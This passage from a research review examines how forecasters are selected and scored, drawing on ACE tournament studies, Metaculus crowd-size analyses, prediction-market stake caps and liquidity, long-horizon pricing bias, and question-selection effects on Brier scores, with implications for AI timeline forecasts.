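By a rough estimate, ten elite teams had already gained nearly all the accuracy that a larger crowd could provide. If the teams' errors were independent, the s²/n formula and the 0.010 improvement from two teams to ten imply that an unlimited number of teams would have scored about 0.164.

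Mannes and colleagues (2014) and Goldstein and colleagues (2014) found that small crowds with good records tend to outperform larger, less selective ones. Atanasov and colleagues later extended the finding to markets. Drawing on Mannes and colleagues, they suggest at least five to ten forecasters per question. They also expect that admitting the top 5% instead of the top 2% would reduce accuracy only slightly, but they could not test this because only the top 2% had worked together.

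A more recent test comes closer to the choice a survey organiser faces, because its full crowd includes the people the screen would select. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, took the first 30 forecasts on each of a set of ACE questions, all from people who had also forecast the season before. They compared the combined forecast of all 30 with that of the 20 or 10 highest-ranked people, using several ranking methods.

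Ranking forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season was among the rules that helped most. Fewer rules improved significantly on the median of all 30 than on the mean, and the median already limits the influence of extreme answers. Surveys of AI timelines usually report medians, so screening may improve them less.

### Ways to find good forecasters

The Good Judgment Project needed thousands of volunteers and about a hundred resolved questions a season to find its superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for quicker methods. For each of 515 solo forecasters, they randomly split the questions into two halves, measured behaviour and accuracy on one half, and checked how well each measure predicted accuracy on the other. The forecasters had taken their tests before the forecasting began.

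| Screen | Needs outcomes? | Correlation with accuracy | Expected lead of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | Yes | 0.74 | 1.79 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | No | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | No | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| Updating often | No | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning tests | No | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Political knowledge test | No | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | No | 0.10 | 0.24 |
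| Self-rated expertise | No | 0.00 | 0 |

The last column shows each correlation multiplied by 2.42, as in the earlier calculation for a top 2%. The units are standard deviations of the accuracy score.

People's behavior predicts their forecasting accuracy better than their self-reports do. People who rated themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate than others. Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but the questionnaire that distinguishes them had no significant relation to accuracy in the ACE tournament.

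#### Past accuracy

The correlation of 0.74 is between forecasters' results on two random halves of their questions. An organiser usually wants to know who will do well next year, which is harder to predict. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 for people who stated probabilities, and at 0.25 and 0.18 for market traders. A trader can make or lose most of a season's money on one large bet, so luck affects traders' rankings more. These figures exclude everyone promoted to superforecaster, which may make skill look less stable than it was.

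Market results still seemed to identify the best forecasters, since traders promoted to elite teams did about as well there as people promoted from the other groups. However, only 21 superforecasters had come straight from a market, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

Karvetski and colleagues report a much higher correlation between seasons, averaging 0.70. They multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person answered, so part of the correlation may reflect people being equally active in both seasons.

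#### Tests taken in advance

A new tournament has no track records to screen forecasters on. Researchers used IARPA's follow-up contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to study what tests can add at that stage. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed the contest's 2018 season, in which 1,939 people in their research group took about 50 minutes of tests on numerical and abstract reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

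Only 559 of these people went on to forecast, and 326 made at least five forecasts. Among those 326, test results together with age, gender and education explained 14% of the differences in skill. Accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve correlated with accuracy on the remaining 94 at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure of accuracy. The researchers found that tests are useful when little is known about a forecaster's past performance, and that track records become the better guide as they accumulate.

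Reasoning tests may lose much of their value once people have made forecasts, even before any question resolves. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the measures that need no outcomes, the tests added almost nothing to the information in people's forecasts. The most informative measures were how close people's first forecasts were to the crowd's, how far those forecasts were from 50%, and how people updated. Reasoning tests are therefore most useful to an organiser who has to choose people before seeing any of their forecasts.

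#### Scores that need no outcomes

Closeness to the crowd did better than any other measure that can be computed before questions resolve. It is calculated like a Brier score, but with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. A person who forecasts 40% when the crowd's forecast is 30% receives a penalty of 2 × (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02. The measure works when the combined forecast is more accurate than most individual forecasters, because people close to it then tend to be close to the truth.

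Scores based on other people's answers are attractive for questions that will stay open for decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein consider a hypothetical public tournament on existential risk, with some questions lasting 100 years. They expect these scores to be the most useful way to identify skill there, and accuracy records to be of little use early on.

However, such scores penalize anyone who avoids the crowd's shared error. Suppose a crowd puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% when the right figure is 25%. A forecaster who says 25% receives a penalty of 0.08, and one who says 5% receives none. In the earlier formula's terms, screening on these scores can select people with less noise (s) but not people with less shared error (b). It could help a small panel match a large crowd, but it cannot show whether the large crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein also warn that it may miss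 accurate people with unusual views.

In a variant called reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict the consensus of a separate group, such as people with strong records. Their scores then reflect that group's shared errors instead of the original crowd's. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for their guess about everyone else's. It favours answers that are more common than people predicted, so it can reward a correct minority. ACE did not collect that guess for all its forecasts, so Atanasov and Himmelstein could not compare this method with the others.

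#### The quality of written reasons

Many ACE forecasters explained their forecasts in writing. Karvetski and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to check 55,463 of these explanations for 60 patterns. Some patterns, such as using statistics from similar past cases, were expected to indicate good forecasting, and others, such as oversimplifying, bad forecasting. The researchers then used resolved questions to set each pattern's weight in an overall score.

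The score correlated at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, because one outcome involves so much luck. Its correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was 0.51. In a separate test of predicting accuracy in a later season, the correlation was 0.55 for the score, 0.70 for past accuracy and 0.57 for the size of people's updates.

The score was more useful for identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 between the first and third groups, by 0.12 between the fourth and sixth, and by 0.08 between the seventh and ninth. An organiser could use the score to decide whom to leave out, but it would be a poor way to choose the top 2%.

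On a subset of explanations that other forecasters had rated, the readers' ratings correlated with the accuracy of the forecasters who wrote them at 0.40, somewhat below the model-based score's 0.50. Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

The model-based score also worked on a separate set of forecasts made after GPT-4o's training data ended, with a correlation of 0.46, so the results probably don't depend on the model having memorised outcomes. A newcomer can receive a score without a track record, but setting the weights still requires resolved questions.

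### Choosing and testing people on the same questions

If an organiser ranks a large group of forecasters by accuracy, keeps the top 2%, and advertises their scores on the questions used to rank them, those scores will average 2.42 standard deviations better than the whole group's average, even if the ranking is entirely luck.

The ACE results show roughly how far such a lead would regress to the mean. Atanasov and colleagues found that rankings in one season correlated with rankings in the next at 0.38 for people who stated probabilities and 0.20 for traders, combining the tournament's seasons. At those values, a lead of 2.42 standard deviations would fall the following season to 0.92 for people who stated probabilities and 0.48 for traders. An organiser who reported the original lead would overstate the group's ability by a factor of about 2.6 if its members stated probabilities and 5 if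 they were traders.

The comparison of elite and sub-elite crowds avoids this error. The project chose its superforecasters on results from the first three seasons, and Atanasov and colleagues compared the crowds on questions from the fourth. They also used earlier seasons to set the weights and the extremising constant.

The same error can affect tests of a screening method. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations both for the questions used to calculate a measure and for the other half:

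| Measure | Same questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the first forecast | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Closeness to the crowd | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Frequency of updating | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Measures that use outcomes lose the most correlation with accuracy on new questions, because a lucky outcome improves both the measure and the accuracy it is meant to predict when both come from the same questions. How often someone updates their forecasts does not depend on outcomes in this way, and its correlation with accuracy hardly changes. The reviewed results include a study by Kurvers and colleagues, in which agreement with other forecasters had a rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. That figure comes from a single set of questions, so it probably overstates how well the method would select forecasters for new questions.

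Fitting a formula after the outcomes are known can be much less misleading than selecting forecasters that way. When Atanasov and colleagues extremised the elite market's prices with a constant from the previous season, the Brier score was 0.161. With the constant that worked best on the test questions, it was 0.158. Adjusting a single constant can fit little of the chance variation in 136 outcomes, whereas ranking thousands of people can fit a great deal of it.

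### Superforecasters and experts

The elite teams' success led to a well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2016 working paper by Seth Goldstein and others for this result. That paper assessed forecasts from the intelligence community's own prediction market, while the superforecasters had worked in team polls.

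The superforecasters and the analysts therefore differed in both their members and their forecasting method. Method alone can make a noticeable difference. In ACE's third season, two market designs with randomly assigned traders differed by 14% in Brier score. The result is good evidence that the superforecasters' system outperformed the analysts' system, but weaker evidence that the superforecasters themselves were better forecasters. A fair test of expertise would have both groups use the same method and screen the analysts by their track records too.

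Studies of credentials avoid the problem of different methods, and most have found little connection with accuracy. In the sample of 515 solo forecasters, having an advanced degree was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, which limited the variation in education. Atanasov and Himmelstein also review forecasts of medical research. Physicians who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results slightly less well than outside observers, but the difference was not statistically significant. One study found no relation between a researcher's citation record and accuracy, and another found a weak positive correlation of 0.15.

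These findings are a reason not to screen forecasters by credentials alone. They do not rule out that subject knowledge helps, since forecasters without credentials can still read what experts have written. Nearly all the evidence is about geopolitics, economics and medicine, and Atanasov and Himmelstein leave open whether expertise matters more in other fields.

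## Limits on participation in platforms and markets

In the ACE tournament, small groups of superforecasters were more accurate than crowds several times their size. On Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, a few people with good records usually did worse than the full crowd.

### Crowd size on Metaculus

Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, compared selected groups with the full crowd on the site's yes/no questions. For each question, he ranked participants by their reputation score before the question opened. He then recalculated the Community Prediction, the site's recency-weighted median, using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people. The sample contained 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 of them had at least 200 and 27 had at least 600.

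The selected groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. Bosse also compared them with a crowd of everyone else. The top five always did worse than that crowd, while the top 30 did better on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters but worse on questions with more.

Bosse also drew small groups at random. Their members were on average as skilled as the crowd, so the difference in accuracy between these groups and the full crowd reflects group size. The random groups did much worse than both the full crowd and the selected groups. The reputation score therefore seems to identify better forecasters, but the extra skill of up to 30 people did not make up for leaving everyone else out.

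The selected groups became more accurate as they grew to 30 people, the largest size analyzed, so these data do not show a point at which adding good forecasters stops helping. Even removing the people with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate. Newcomers start with a below-average reputation, so this step may have removed more new forecasters than bad ones.

Questions with more forecasters generally had better scores, but Bosse suspects that many of them were easier. As he raised the minimum number of forecasters, the scores of all the groups moved together, including those of fixed-size groups. A reader who compared crowd size with Brier scores found a correlation of only −0.08.

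Differences in effort probably explain part of the conflict with ACE, where superforecasters updated often. Bosse's top forecasters were ordinary users, some of whom may have forecast once and never returned. He also scored each group over the whole time a question was open, during which a large crowd keeps supplying new forecasts as a small group's go out of date. Bosse notes that ten very good forecasters might do better than a crowd of 200 on a single afternoon but worse over two years. This matters more for a Metaculus question about AGI, which may stay open for decades, than for a one-off survey about AI.

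The result also depends on the reputation score, which rewards participation as well as accuracy and tends to penalise people who join a question late. Mannes and colleagues ranked people by average error instead, and their selected groups had a slight advantage across 90 data sets.

The Metaculus Prediction did better than both the full crowd's median and the selected groups in most comparisons. Bosse's analysis does not separate the effect of weighting forecasters by past performance from the effect of extremising. He suspects that questions with numerical answers, including those about AI dates, could give quite different results.

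### Caps on traders and stakes

PredictIt, an American political prediction market launched by a New Zealand university, admitted at most 5,000 traders to a contract and let each invest up to $850. Sethi (2015) explains in *Prediction Market Design* that it operated as a research project under a no-action letter from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. In July 2025, PredictIt removed the cap on traders and raised the investment limit to $3,500.

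A ceiling on traders excludes latecomers whatever they know. A ceiling on stakes lets them in but gives everyone a similar influence on the price. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use a simple model in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits. Suppose 100 casual traders stake $500 each and think an event is 40% likely, while one trader with $100,000 thinks it is 60% likely:

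| Limit on each trader's stake | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| $3,500 | 41% |
| $850 | 40% |

If the right answer is 60%, the price is 20 points too low with the $850 cap and 7 points too low without it. If the right answer is 40%, the cap makes the price almost right instead of 13 points too high. A cap therefore helps when the richest traders are wrong and hurts when they are right. Raising PredictIt's limit to $3,500 makes little difference in this example.

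Something similar happened in 2024 on Polymarket, an offshore market without such caps. One trader used several accounts to build a position on Donald Trump reportedly worth more than $30 million. Over the last month of the campaign, the probability of a Trump victory averaged 2.4 percentage points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of this gap the trader caused.

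Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms that strictly limit stakes, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Some newer platforms allow eligible traders to hold positions worth millions of dollars, so the older results may not apply to them.

### What the 2024 election shows about caps

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. They report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance on the eve of the election, while accuracy averaged 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The platform with the tightest limits of the three therefore looks the most accurate. For the national presidential race, Crane and Strumpf found exactly the opposite order:

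| Platform | Accuracy across its political markets (Clinton and Huang) | Brier score, national race (Crane and Strumpf) | Average probability of a Trump victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | 93% | 0.219 | 53% |
| Kalshi | 78% | 0.185 | 57% |
| Polymarket | 67% | 0.166 | 60% |

The Brier scores are on the 0-to-1 scale and cover the final month.

Clinton and Huang counted all active political markets, and the platforms listed different ones. A platform that offers many close or obscure contests will get more of them wrong even if its traders are just as skilled.

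Crane and Strumpf's comparison avoids this problem by using the same race for every platform, but a single race is weak evidence of accuracy. Trump won, so the platforms that gave him the highest probability got the best scores. A constant 53% forecast of a Trump win would have scored 0.221, and a constant 59.5%, Polymarket's average, 0.164. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored 0.281 and 0.354, and PredictIt would have come out ahead.

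The difference was smaller on four other races that PredictIt and Kalshi both covered. PredictIt scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 on the presidential vote in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 on the Senate races in Arizona and Ohio. These races partly depended on the same national swing, so they add less evidence than four independent events would.

Fees also differed. In April 2016, PredictIt's prices for the party that would win the presidency added up to 108% (Sethi, 2016). A trader could bet against all three listed outcomes for $1.96 and be certain of receiving $2.00. Without fees, traders would have exploited this gap until it disappeared. Sethi adds that such prices would never have appeared on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which capped stakes even more tightly, so a cap alone cannot explain them.

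According to DL News, the researchers think Polymarket's nearly unlimited stakes drew a "different class of traders", who were more aggressive and willing to take risks. A cap may therefore change who joins a market as well as how much they can bet.

The uncapped platforms' prices were also not independent. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) examined nine betting platforms and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, the incorporation of new information into prices, to Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange. Kalshi's good scores may partly reflect traders who copied prices from elsewhere. Any copying was imperfect, though. Clinton and Huang found different prices for identical contracts and opportunities for riskless profit that peaked in the last two weeks.

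A study comparing PredictIt before and after its July 2025 change would hold more of these differences constant, but none seems to be available yet. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 working paper by Eric Zitzewitz on how the old stake limit affected prices. Separating the effects of the two limits would be hard even in a good study, because PredictIt changed both at once.

Studying trades within a single platform avoids differences in fees and rules between platforms. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that large political trades on Kalshi were associated with prices too close to 50%. It does not recommend tighter limits, because the evidence is too weak and large trades may also contain information.

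### When an unrepresentative group of traders distorts the price

Limits are one reason why traders may differ from the wider public, but people also choose whether to trade. Crane and Strumpf's model of selected participation shows when this matters. In an election market, the error in the price is approximately

s × ρ × Δ

where Δ is the difference between traders and voters on some characteristic, weighted by the money each trader commits. ρ measures how far traders' views of the electorate depend on their own characteristics, and s is how much the estimated chance of winning changes when the perceived electorate changes.

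Suppose traders live in areas where the Republican vote share is on average 20 points below the national figure. If each trader's estimate of the national vote is shifted a tenth of the way towards their own area's vote, the average estimate is 2 points too low. If each point of vote share changes the Republican's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the market price is 10 points too low. The error disappears if traders' estimates do not depend on where they live, or if the traders resemble the electorate.

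As with averaging, adding more traders does not remove a bias that they share.

Kalshi's traders in 2024 were very unlike the electorate. About 86% were men and half were under 30. Weighted by the money they traded, the Republican share of the vote in their areas averaged 28%, compared with 49% for the population. The price favoured Trump, although it would have leaned towards Harris if traders had bought the candidate their neighbours preferred.

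Crane and Strumpf then looked at whether traders' politics affected what they bought. They did not know how individuals voted, so they used the vote in each person's home zip code to estimate how much more of their money Republicans put on Republican outcomes than Democrats did:

| Trades per person | Share of trading volume | Estimated partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.8 points |
| 2–10 | 1.9% | 6.9 points |
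| 11–100 | 4.7% | 4.5 points |
| More than 100 | 93.3% | −0.2 points |

The partisan traders accounted for little of the money, so they had little effect on the price. The most active traders, who each made more than 5,000 trades, bought presidential contracts at prices that implied a 51.8% chance of winning, and the contracts won 50.8% of the time.

Many heavy traders buy both sides of a contract to profit from price movements, so their purchases are weak evidence of their opinions. When Crane and Strumpf looked only at heavy traders who mostly bought one side, they still found a partisan gap of 4.8 points. Frequent trading does not seem to remove political bias from everyone with an opinion on the result. On Kalshi, however, people who traded both sides supplied about four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume.

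On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats placed 36%, a gap of 22 points. Crane and Strumpf argue that less partisan traders dominated Kalshi but that the $850 cap kept them from dominating PredictIt. The gap fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because only 239 of the PredictIt traders were registered with a major party and the Kalshi data come from a different election. Kalshi's occasional traders in strongly partisan areas showed larger gaps, of 31 to 37 points, so PredictIt's traders were not unusually partisan as individuals.

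The Kalshi result may not carry over to AI questions. In an election, someone can support Harris and still expect Trump to win. But people who trade on AGI dates may do so because they already expect rapid progress, which is itself a belief about the outcome. Crane and Strumpf expect repeated losses to discourage biased traders, but a market on a distant date gives traders few results to learn from.

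### Thin markets and automated market makers

Kalshi's least accurate election markets were among those with the least money. Its contracts on 24 House of Representatives districts attracted $236,000 in total, less than $10,000 each on average. Over six days, their Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's statistical model. In the Senate races, which attracted about $10 million, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than the model. Crane and Strumpf caution that the House sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from chance. Data from TradeSports, an older exchange, suggest that more liquid markets are not always more accurate.

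In a continuous double auction, the classic market design, a market with few traders can stop conveying information. Suppose the highest offer to buy a contract is $0.20 and the lowest offer to sell is $0.45. A trader who thinks the contract is worth $0.35 will accept neither. They can post their own offer, but if nobody takes it, the last traded price may be weeks old.

Hanson's automated market maker avoids this because it always quotes a price. It scored 14% better than the other market design in ACE's third season. In Atanasov and colleagues' comparison, which covered 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters, its advantage was greatest on questions with little trading.

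The organiser pays for this by accepting a possible loss. For yes/no contracts that pay $1, *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the maximum loss as b × ln 2, where b is the constant in Hanson's formula:

| b | Cost of moving the price from 50% to 60% | Organiser's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | About $56 | $173 |
| 25,000 | About $5,600 | $17,329 |

One person with $56 can change the forecast by ten points at the smaller value, while an organiser who ran 100 AI questions at the larger value could lose up to $1.7 million.

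Prices for very unlikely events are particularly expensive to correct. With b at 25,000, a trader who believed that a catastrophe had a 1% chance would have to spend about $40,200 to move the market price from 5% to 1%. Their expected profit would be only about $620, or 1.5%, which gives them little reason to trade even though an automated market maker guarantees that they can.

### Questions that take years to resolve

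Distant questions give traders another reason to stay away. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and a trader thinks the event is 60% likely. She buys 1,000 contracts for $500 and expects to get back $600, a gain of 20% however long she has to wait. The alternative is a bond that pays 4% a year:

| Years until resolution | Expected annual return on the contracts | Value of $500 in the bond |
|---|---|---|
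| 1 | 20% | $520 |
| 5 | 3.7% | $608 |
| 20 | 0.9% | $1,096 |

Over five years, the bond is better and carries less risk. Over 20 years, it beats the contracts even for someone certain the event will happen, because the contracts can pay at most $1,000. A trader can sell early if the price rises, but may struggle to find a buyer in a thin market.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a related distortion that Werner Antweiler identified in 2012. Long waits push prices towards 50%, because betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it. Suppose an event has a 5% chance but its contract trades at $0.10. Betting against it costs $0.90 and returns $0.95 on average, a gain of 5.6%. If the question takes two years to resolve, a 4% bond earns about 8%, so few people will correct the price. This would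 make the market price of a small catastrophic risk too high.

Page and Clemen (2013) studied more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Traders also know less about distant events, so having capital tied up until a market closes may explain only part of the bias.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, these policies were too new to test on long-running markets, so he simulated them. In each of 400 sessions, the language model GPT-5.2 controlled ten traders. Each trader received $10,000 and private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The event resolved after either four days or two years, and the traders could put unused money into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky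 one with an expected return of 10%.

| Time to resolution | Interest on positions | Error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait greatly reduced participation but increased the price error by only 0.7 points, while an extension of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about 6. Interest removed about 83% of the 0.7-point increase. Traders had equally good evidence at both horizons, so the simulation isolates the effect of tying up money.

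The problem may be worse in real markets than in Maresca's experiment, which left out cautious traders after they rarely took part in pilot runs. Two years is also short for a question about AGI. It is uncertain whether language models respond to lost investment income as people do.

Interest would help less with the 20-year contract. If the price stayed at $0.50 and the trader put her 4% interest into bonds, she could expect about $1,196 after 20 years, compared with $1,096 from the bond alone. The extra $100 amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, and to get it she would have to accept a 40% chance of losing her original $500. Even with interest, few traders would have much reason to correct a ten-point error in the price of a contract on AGI by 2046.

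## How the choice of questions changes measured accuracy

Few people will tie up money in questions that take decades to resolve, so most of what is known about forecasting accuracy comes from questions that resolved sooner. Organisers chose which questions to ask, forecasters chose which to answer, and only those with known answers could be scored. Each of these kinds of selection can change a measured score even if nobody's skill changes.

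### Easy and hard questions

Suppose an event has probability b, and a forecaster knows this and says b. With probability b the event happens and the squared error is (1 − b)². Otherwise the squared error is b². On the 0-to-1 scale, which all the studies below use, the expected Brier score is therefore:

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use this formula to show why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who knows the true odds expects 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance and 0.25 on an even chance. The average depends on how many of each the organiser asks:

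| Events with a 5% chance | Even chances | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions | 20% | 0.088 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.149 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2095 |

The forecaster is equally well informed in every row. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.12, about four times the lead that superforecasters had over ordinary teams in the ACE tournament (0.031 on this scale) when each group's forecasts were combined by simple averaging.

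The mix of questions also determines which skills count. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 questions about rare events and 50 about events with even odds. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions, for an average error of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the error on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.099. The second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first cannot do any better on the rare events.

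The Brier score penalizes mistakes about small probabilities lightly. If a forecaster says p when the true probability is b, the expected score worsens by (p − b)². Saying 5% when the truth is 1% adds a penalty of 0.0016, while saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Screening forecasters by Brier score will therefore mostly select people who are good at middling probabilities, although the difference between 1% and 5% often matters in forecasts of catastrophe. The logarithmic score treats the two mistakes more equally, with expected penalties of 0.025 and 0.020.

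The crowd's measured accuracy varies widely with the platform and subject of the questions. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 914 yes/no questions from five platforms for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. The crowd's Brier score was 0.104 on questions from Metaculus and 0.200 on those from Manifold, a play-money market. By subject, it ranged from 0.063 for health and biology to 0.171 for sports. Metaculus users may be better forecasters than Manifold users, or they may get easier questions, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

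Some large question sets contain few questions about AI. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with human forecasters, had 6,402 questions in a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Half came from a single database of armed conflicts, and only 4% were about science and technology.

The answers to a long list of questions can also depend on one event. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all follow from an election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who honestly says 50% throughout scores 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question with complete confidence scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The confident forecaster's average score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but they have a 50% chance of ranking first. Questions about AI have a similar problem, because the general pace of progress affects many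 of them at once.

Finally, people choose which results to talk about. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, avoided this selection by analysing all but ten of the contests they could extract from a long-running American survey of economists, 15,455 in total. The economists' combined forecast was off by about 20% on average, compared with 22% for a randomly chosen economist and 15% for the winner of each contest. The combined forecast was within 5% of the right answer in 58% of contests, so anyone reporting only successes would have had many to choose from. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that selective attention is the most likely explanation for the crowd's reputation for remarkable accuracy.

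### When forecasters choose their own questions

On an open platform, two people can forecast for a year and hardly answer the same questions. In this hypothetical example, the first forecaster mostly answers questions about rare events and knows only the odds that everyone else knows. The second prefers even chances and has some real insight into them:

| | Questions answered | Average Brier score | Difference from the crowd on the same questions |
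|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80 rare events, 20 even chances | 0.088 | 0 |
| Second forecaster | 20 rare events, 80 even chances | 0.1295 | −0.08 |

An organiser who ranked them by Brier score would pick the wrong one. The last column corrects this by subtracting the crowd's score on each question, so a forecaster gets credit only for beating other people on the same questions. But a relative score depends on who else answered. If only the best forecasters attempt a difficult question, one who matches their average gets no credit.

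A more elaborate correction uses item response theory, which test designers use to estimate each exam question's difficulty and each candidate's ability at the same time. *An IRT forecasting model* applies it to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The model's skill estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier Brier scores did.

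The choice of questions can be a sign of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that including this information in a model can improve estimates of ability. This gives some support to screens that reward participation, such as Metaculus' reputation score. The link could weaken if forecasters learned that answering more questions would raise their rating.

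ForecastBench relies heavily on such corrections. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on it. But the superforecasters had answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems were answering new ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected in April that the comparison was extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its description of the design is accurate.

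For questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, the benchmark subtracts the squared error of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, reports that in simulated contests, rankings based on the institute's adjustment had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus' relative score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

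Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. In the benchmark's published data, Dominus found that when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so harder questions make forecasters look better relative to the market. The effect was negligible for the superforecasters. Adjusting for their mix of questions moved their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

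Published ForecastBench scores also change when the difficulty of the question pool changes. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool back to each adjusted score, then converts the result to an index on which higher is better. As harder questions entered the pool, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed.

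#### A ranking that reversed

Halawi and colleagues give a clear historical example of what selection can do. They built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, reasoned about each question and averaged several forecasts. On the full test set the human crowd won. The researchers then let the system forecast only under conditions that suited it:

| Forecasts counted | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
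| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Only when the crowd was between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Also early in the question's life, with at least five relevant articles | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The last row covers 22% of the forecasts and 43% of the questions. Halawi and colleagues chose these conditions using an earlier set of questions and tested them on a separate set. A practical reason for the exercise was that human forecasters may also skip questions.

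However, the first condition removes the questions on which the crowd knew most. A crowd that says 3% about something that doesn't happen gets an almost perfect score, and the lower rows exclude those successes. Both scores there are close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and the system's lead of 0.007 was only a little more than 1.5 standard errors. The result is poor evidence that the system was the better forecaster, but it is useful for deciding when to consult the system, since averaging it with the crowd under these conditions gave 0.237, better than either alone.

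### Questions that resolve early

Questions about dates create a different problem. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 independent events a median time of 10 years, and each event has a constant hazard, meaning that it has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened yet. The expected share of events that have happened after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/10).

| Years since the forecast | Events that have happened | Earlier than the median forecast | Later |
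|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 30 | 88 | 50 | 38 |

An analyst who looks at the resolved questions after three years will find 19 events, which happened on average about eight and a half years earlier than forecast. These forecasts will all look too slow, although the forecasters made no mistake. This bias shrinks slowly, and even after 30 years, 57% of the resolved events will have happened earlier than forecast.

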